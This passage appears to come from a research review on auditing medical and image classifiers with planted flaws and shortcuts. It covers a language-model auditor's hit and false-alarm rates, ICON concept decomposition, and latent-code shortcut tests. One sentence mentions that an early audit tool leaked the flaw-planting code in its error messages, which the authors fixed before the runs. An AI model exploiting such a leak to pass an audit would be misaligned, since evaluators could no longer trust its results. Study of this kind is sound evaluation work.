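An auditor has a reason to use a surrogate when the classifier can't be replaced, but that doesn't show that the surrogate is right. A surrogate chosen by the company under audit can also mislead, so the auditor should fit one independently. The auditor can use its weights to choose which edits to try, and should report how the classifier responds to them. For example, the finding that enlarging the bone spur raised the classifier's score in 85 of 100 knees remains true even if the surrogate that suggested the edit is otherwise wrong.

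## Audits in which the flaw was known beforehand

An auditor may find that enlarging the bone spur raises a classifier's score in 85 of 100 knees, but can't tell how many other faults the audit missed, because nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's faults. Researchers can instead plant flaws in several models and count how often an auditor who doesn't know what the flaws are finds them. If they include some models with no planted flaw, they can also count false alarms.

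### Planted flaws in stroke models

Liu and Yang ran such a test in November 2026, in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. Their data are tabular, so the results apply to images only by analogy. Each stroke patient has 25 entries, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. They trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (a sum of curves, one per variable, plus some pairwise terms), gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. One model of each kind predicted death within six months, and another predicted death or dependency. All eight had an AUC of about 0.79.

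From each clean model, Liu and Yang made three flawed copies by adding an error δ to its log-odds:

$$f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x).$$

One copy's log-odds were 1 too low for a subgroup, such as women who had lost half their field of vision. Another reversed the effect of an established risk factor by subtracting twice that effect. The third had an implausible step, such as a jump of 1 in the log-odds above age 69.

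The auditor was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, which could only submit invented patients and receive the audited model's log-odds. It audited each of the 32 models three times. The models had random identifiers. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for but didn't mention planted flaws, and the tool hid the code that added them. An early version of the tool had exposed this code in its error messages, but Liu and Yang fixed that before the first run. They also set the judging rules beforehand.

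In each run, the language model had to write a surrogate made of linear terms, terms that start at a threshold, and products of two variables. On patients who joined the trial later, these surrogates matched the audited models' log-odds with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for surrogates fitted by an analyst. They were also longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 for the analyst's.

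| Planted flaw | Flawed models | Found by the language model | Found by a purpose-written script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup with too low a risk | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reversed effect | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Implausible step | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The three runs on each model always agreed, so the sample is effectively 24 flawed models, and the 95% interval for the hit rate is 80% to 99%. The script did slightly better, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which kinds of flaw to expect and gave it a list of established risk factors.

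On clean models, 21 of 24 runs falsely reported at least one problem. Runs on clean models averaged 17.3 reported problems, compared with 10.0 on flawed models. Suppose a hospital audits 100 models, 10 of which have a serious flaw, and treats any reported problem as an alarm. At these rates, it would get alarms for about 10 flawed models and 79 clean ones, so only about one alarm in nine would be correct.

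"Clean" means only that nobody planted a flaw in the model. Gradient-boosted trees and explainable boosting machines predict in steps by construction, and they drew about 20 reports per run, compared with 1.5 for logistic regressions. Across all models, 60% of the 1,089 reports that a program could check failed the check fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described effects that were real but small, or that held only for some patients. In 15% of the checkable reports, the program could not find the reported problem at all.

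When the language model found a planted flaw, it listed that flaw first in 68 of 69 runs. But on clean models, the first problem it listed passed the check in only six runs and didn't exist in 11. An auditor would therefore have to test even the first item by querying the model again.

The runs on clean models also produced 601 relationships that the language model labeled unexpected. Only 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of random pairs of variables. Even a faithful description of a model can include relationships that don't hold in later patients, because it includes the noise that the model learned.

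### A missed flaw and a high R²

In all three runs, the language model failed to report a reversed effect in the logistic regression that predicts death. Visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in perceiving where things are, raised the predicted log-odds of death by 0.29 in the clean model and lowered them by 0.29 in the flawed copy. Logistic regressions were nonetheless the easiest models to reproduce, with a mean R² of 0.995.

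The surrogates had probably captured the reversal. The disorder affected 18% of patients, and a surrogate that kept the original effect would be wrong by 0.58 for each of them, or by about 0.10 averaged over all patients. The average error over the eight logistic regressions was only 0.010, or 0.08 in total, which is less than the error from even one such surrogate. The surrogates must therefore have reproduced at least part of the reversed effect, but the language model didn't identify it as a problem, so higher fidelity would hardly have helped.

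A surrogate can also miss a flaw completely and lose almost no R². Suppose it matches the model everywhere else, the flaw shifts the log-odds by δ for a share p of the inputs, and the model's log-odds have variance V. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p\,\delta^2}{V}.$$

If the flaw shifts the score by 1 on 1% of the inputs and the scores have a variance of 2, a surrogate that omits the flaw but is otherwise exact has an R² of 0.995. The loss of 0.005 is less than a third of the difference in R² between the language model's surrogates and the analyst's. A fitting procedure that penalises extra terms may leave the flaw out because including it improves the fit so little. Disagreement flags would also be rare, since the flaw can change at most 1% of the labels, and only where the score is close enough to the threshold.

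One planted flaw affected only 1% of patients, but it was very large. It reversed the effect of unconsciousness in a set of gradient-boosted trees, shifting the log-odds by 3.85 on average. With the same variance of 2, missing it would reduce R² to about 0.93. The language model found it in all three runs. Every other planted flaw affected at least 6% of patients, so the study doesn't show whether an auditor would find a modest flaw in a rare group.

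An auditor can look for such a flaw directly by inventing a patient, scoring the patient once as conscious and once as unconscious, and comparing the two scores, as with edited images.

### ICON and correlated concepts

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) used planted shortcuts to test a method that analyses the activations in each layer of a network, so the method does not suit an auditor who can only send queries. Two established methods also use activations. A linear probe is a linear model that predicts a concept, such as the scanner setting, from the activations in one layer. A concept activation vector is a direction in a layer's activations that separates images with the concept from images without it, and its score measures how the network's output changes along that direction. Both methods examine one concept at a time, so they can make it appear that the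 network uses a concept that is only correlated with one it does use. The same problem affects latent coordinates.

ICON starts with images labelled with all the suspected concepts and the true outcome. It uses partial least squares to find a weighted sum of activations and a weighted sum of concepts that vary together as much as possible, subtracts what they account for, and repeats this on the remainder. It then divides the variance explained by each pair among the original concepts. It enters the concept with the largest weight into a regression first, and assigns each later concept only the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained. The shares of the concepts, the outcome and the unexplained remainder add up to 1.

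Suppose the scanner setting explains 50% of the variance in a layer, and the patient's age is related to the layer only through its correlation of 0.6 with the setting. Age alone would explain 0.6² × 50% = 18%, so a method that tested it separately would give it some importance. ICON adds the setting first and assigns it the full 50%, which leaves nothing for age to explain. But if a network used both concepts, this rule would give the weaker one too little credit, because it assigns all the variance they share to the stronger one.

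Rane and colleagues illustrate the method with a diagram of two hypothetical networks, the more accurate of which relies mainly on the scanner setting. In the real network they audited, which predicts age from brain scans, scanner-related concepts appeared only in early layers. Age explained 77% of the variance in the final prediction, a few other concepts together explained less than 1%, and 22% remained unexplained.

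The planted shortcut was an artificial microscope lens around images of skin lesions. Rane and colleagues added it to between 0% and 90% of the melanomas and trained a network on each version of the dataset. As more melanomas had the lens, its share of the importance that ICON divided among the supplied concepts and diagnoses rose from about 0% to 43% in the final output. The researchers also audited the network trained without the lens, using images in which the lens and melanoma were increasingly correlated. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while the linear probe gave it up to 12% and the scores from concept activation vectors stayed high.

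In simulated images with known causes, ICON's error in dividing importance among concepts was 0.22 in the layer before the output, on a scale from 0 (correct) to 1. The best of seven other methods had an error of 0.39. ICON still assigned more than a fifth of the importance to the wrong concepts.

A simple regression method did slightly better than ICON at the output (0.14 against 0.15). The regression method measures how much R² falls when the auditor removes one concept and refits. An auditor who can only query a classifier can use this method on its scores, but can't follow a concept through the layers to see whether the network recorded it and later discarded it.

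ICON can't identify a shortcut that is missing from the list of concepts. A large unexplained share may mean that the list omits a concept or that the network encodes a listed concept nonlinearly. The unexplained share was about 80% or more in the hidden layers of the skin-lesion networks.

### A planted-shortcut test for latent codes

No published experiment appears to have planted a shortcut in an image classifier, varied whether a latent code can represent it, and counted what a surrogate fitted to that code revealed. Existing studies provide most of what such an experiment would need.

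Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, show how to plant a shortcut and confirm that the classifier uses it. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. They then added the tag to X-rays that the trained classifier had put in other classes, and measured what share moved to the tag's class. They called a classifier "spurious" if this share was above 85% and "normal" if it was below 10% for every planted signal. In a user study with a dog breed classifier, none of the explanation methods tested helped participants detect a shortcut they hadn't been told about. Reviewers in the latent-code test should therefore not know what the shortcut is, or which classifiers have one.

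To vary the code, the experimenter could train one generative model on X-rays with tags and another on the same X-rays without them. An encoder trained without tags may still give tagged images unusual codes. To check for this, the experimenter can add the tag to a random half of some X-rays and fit a linear model to predict its presence from the codes. An accuracy near 50% on new images would confirm that a linear surrogate can't use the tag.

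In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 knees are diseased, and the tag appears on 95% of the diseased knees and 5% of the healthy ones. The classifier responds only to the tag. Both codes record the disease perfectly, but only one records the tag.

| | Code without the tag | Code with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's largest weight | Disease | Tag |
| Flags with the original tags | 50 | 0 |
| Flags after assigning the tags at random | 500 | 0 |

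As with the scanner setting, the evidence appears in the flags if the code lacks the shortcut and in the weights if the code records it. A comparison model that had learned to detect the disease from the true labels would raise 50 and 500 flags with either code.

Even the 50 flagged images could be hard to interpret. They show 25 healthy knees with a tag and 25 diseased knees without one, so half have tags, the same share as among the unflagged images. The reviewer would see the pattern only after separating the flagged images by the classifier's prediction. Tags appear on all the flagged knees classified as diseased and on none of those classified as healthy.

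In practice, a latent code may combine the shortcut with signs of the disease. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear layer to latent codes to predict the true labels. In all six of their datasets, at least one of the three most important coordinates, out of 10 or 32, encoded a shortcut. In chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, however, changing the coordinate for the patient's position also changed the appearance of the lungs. They audited datasets, not an existing classifier. Because every dataset contained a shortcut, the results can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms.

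Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, planted biases in classifiers. They tested 480 combinations of target property, biased property and generative model, and searched in each for a latent direction that changed the classifier's answer but was unrelated to the target property. The average absolute cosine between this direction and the true direction of the bias was 0.23 on one set of images and 0.17 on the other. Two random directions in ten dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.26, so if the codes were that short, these results would be no better than chance. Li and Xu also varied the data used to train the generative models. They optimised the direction against the classifier and did not fit a surrogate to its answers.

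A large weight on the planted shortcut should count as a detection only if the matching edit also changes the real classifier's label. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check. Its method approximates a classifier with a linear model in the latent space and ranks directions by how many decoded edits change the classifier's label. For a classifier of freight and passenger cars, the highest-ranked directions included graffiti, a shortcut other researchers had already reported, and a view along receding rail tracks, which was new. Both shortcuts came from ordinary photographs, so this example can't show how many others the method missed.

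The test should also include classifiers with several shortcuts. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) presents SpotCheck, a set of artificial images for planting groups on which a classifier fails. Methods for finding these groups did better when only one was planted. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) describes SpotCheck's two measures of a method, the share of planted groups it finds and the share of its findings that are false.

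Auditing more separately trained classifiers matters more than repeating the audit of each one, as the identical results of Liu and Yang's repeated runs suggest. If an audit raises no false alarms on eight clean classifiers, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. If it raises none on 24, the upper limit falls to 12%.
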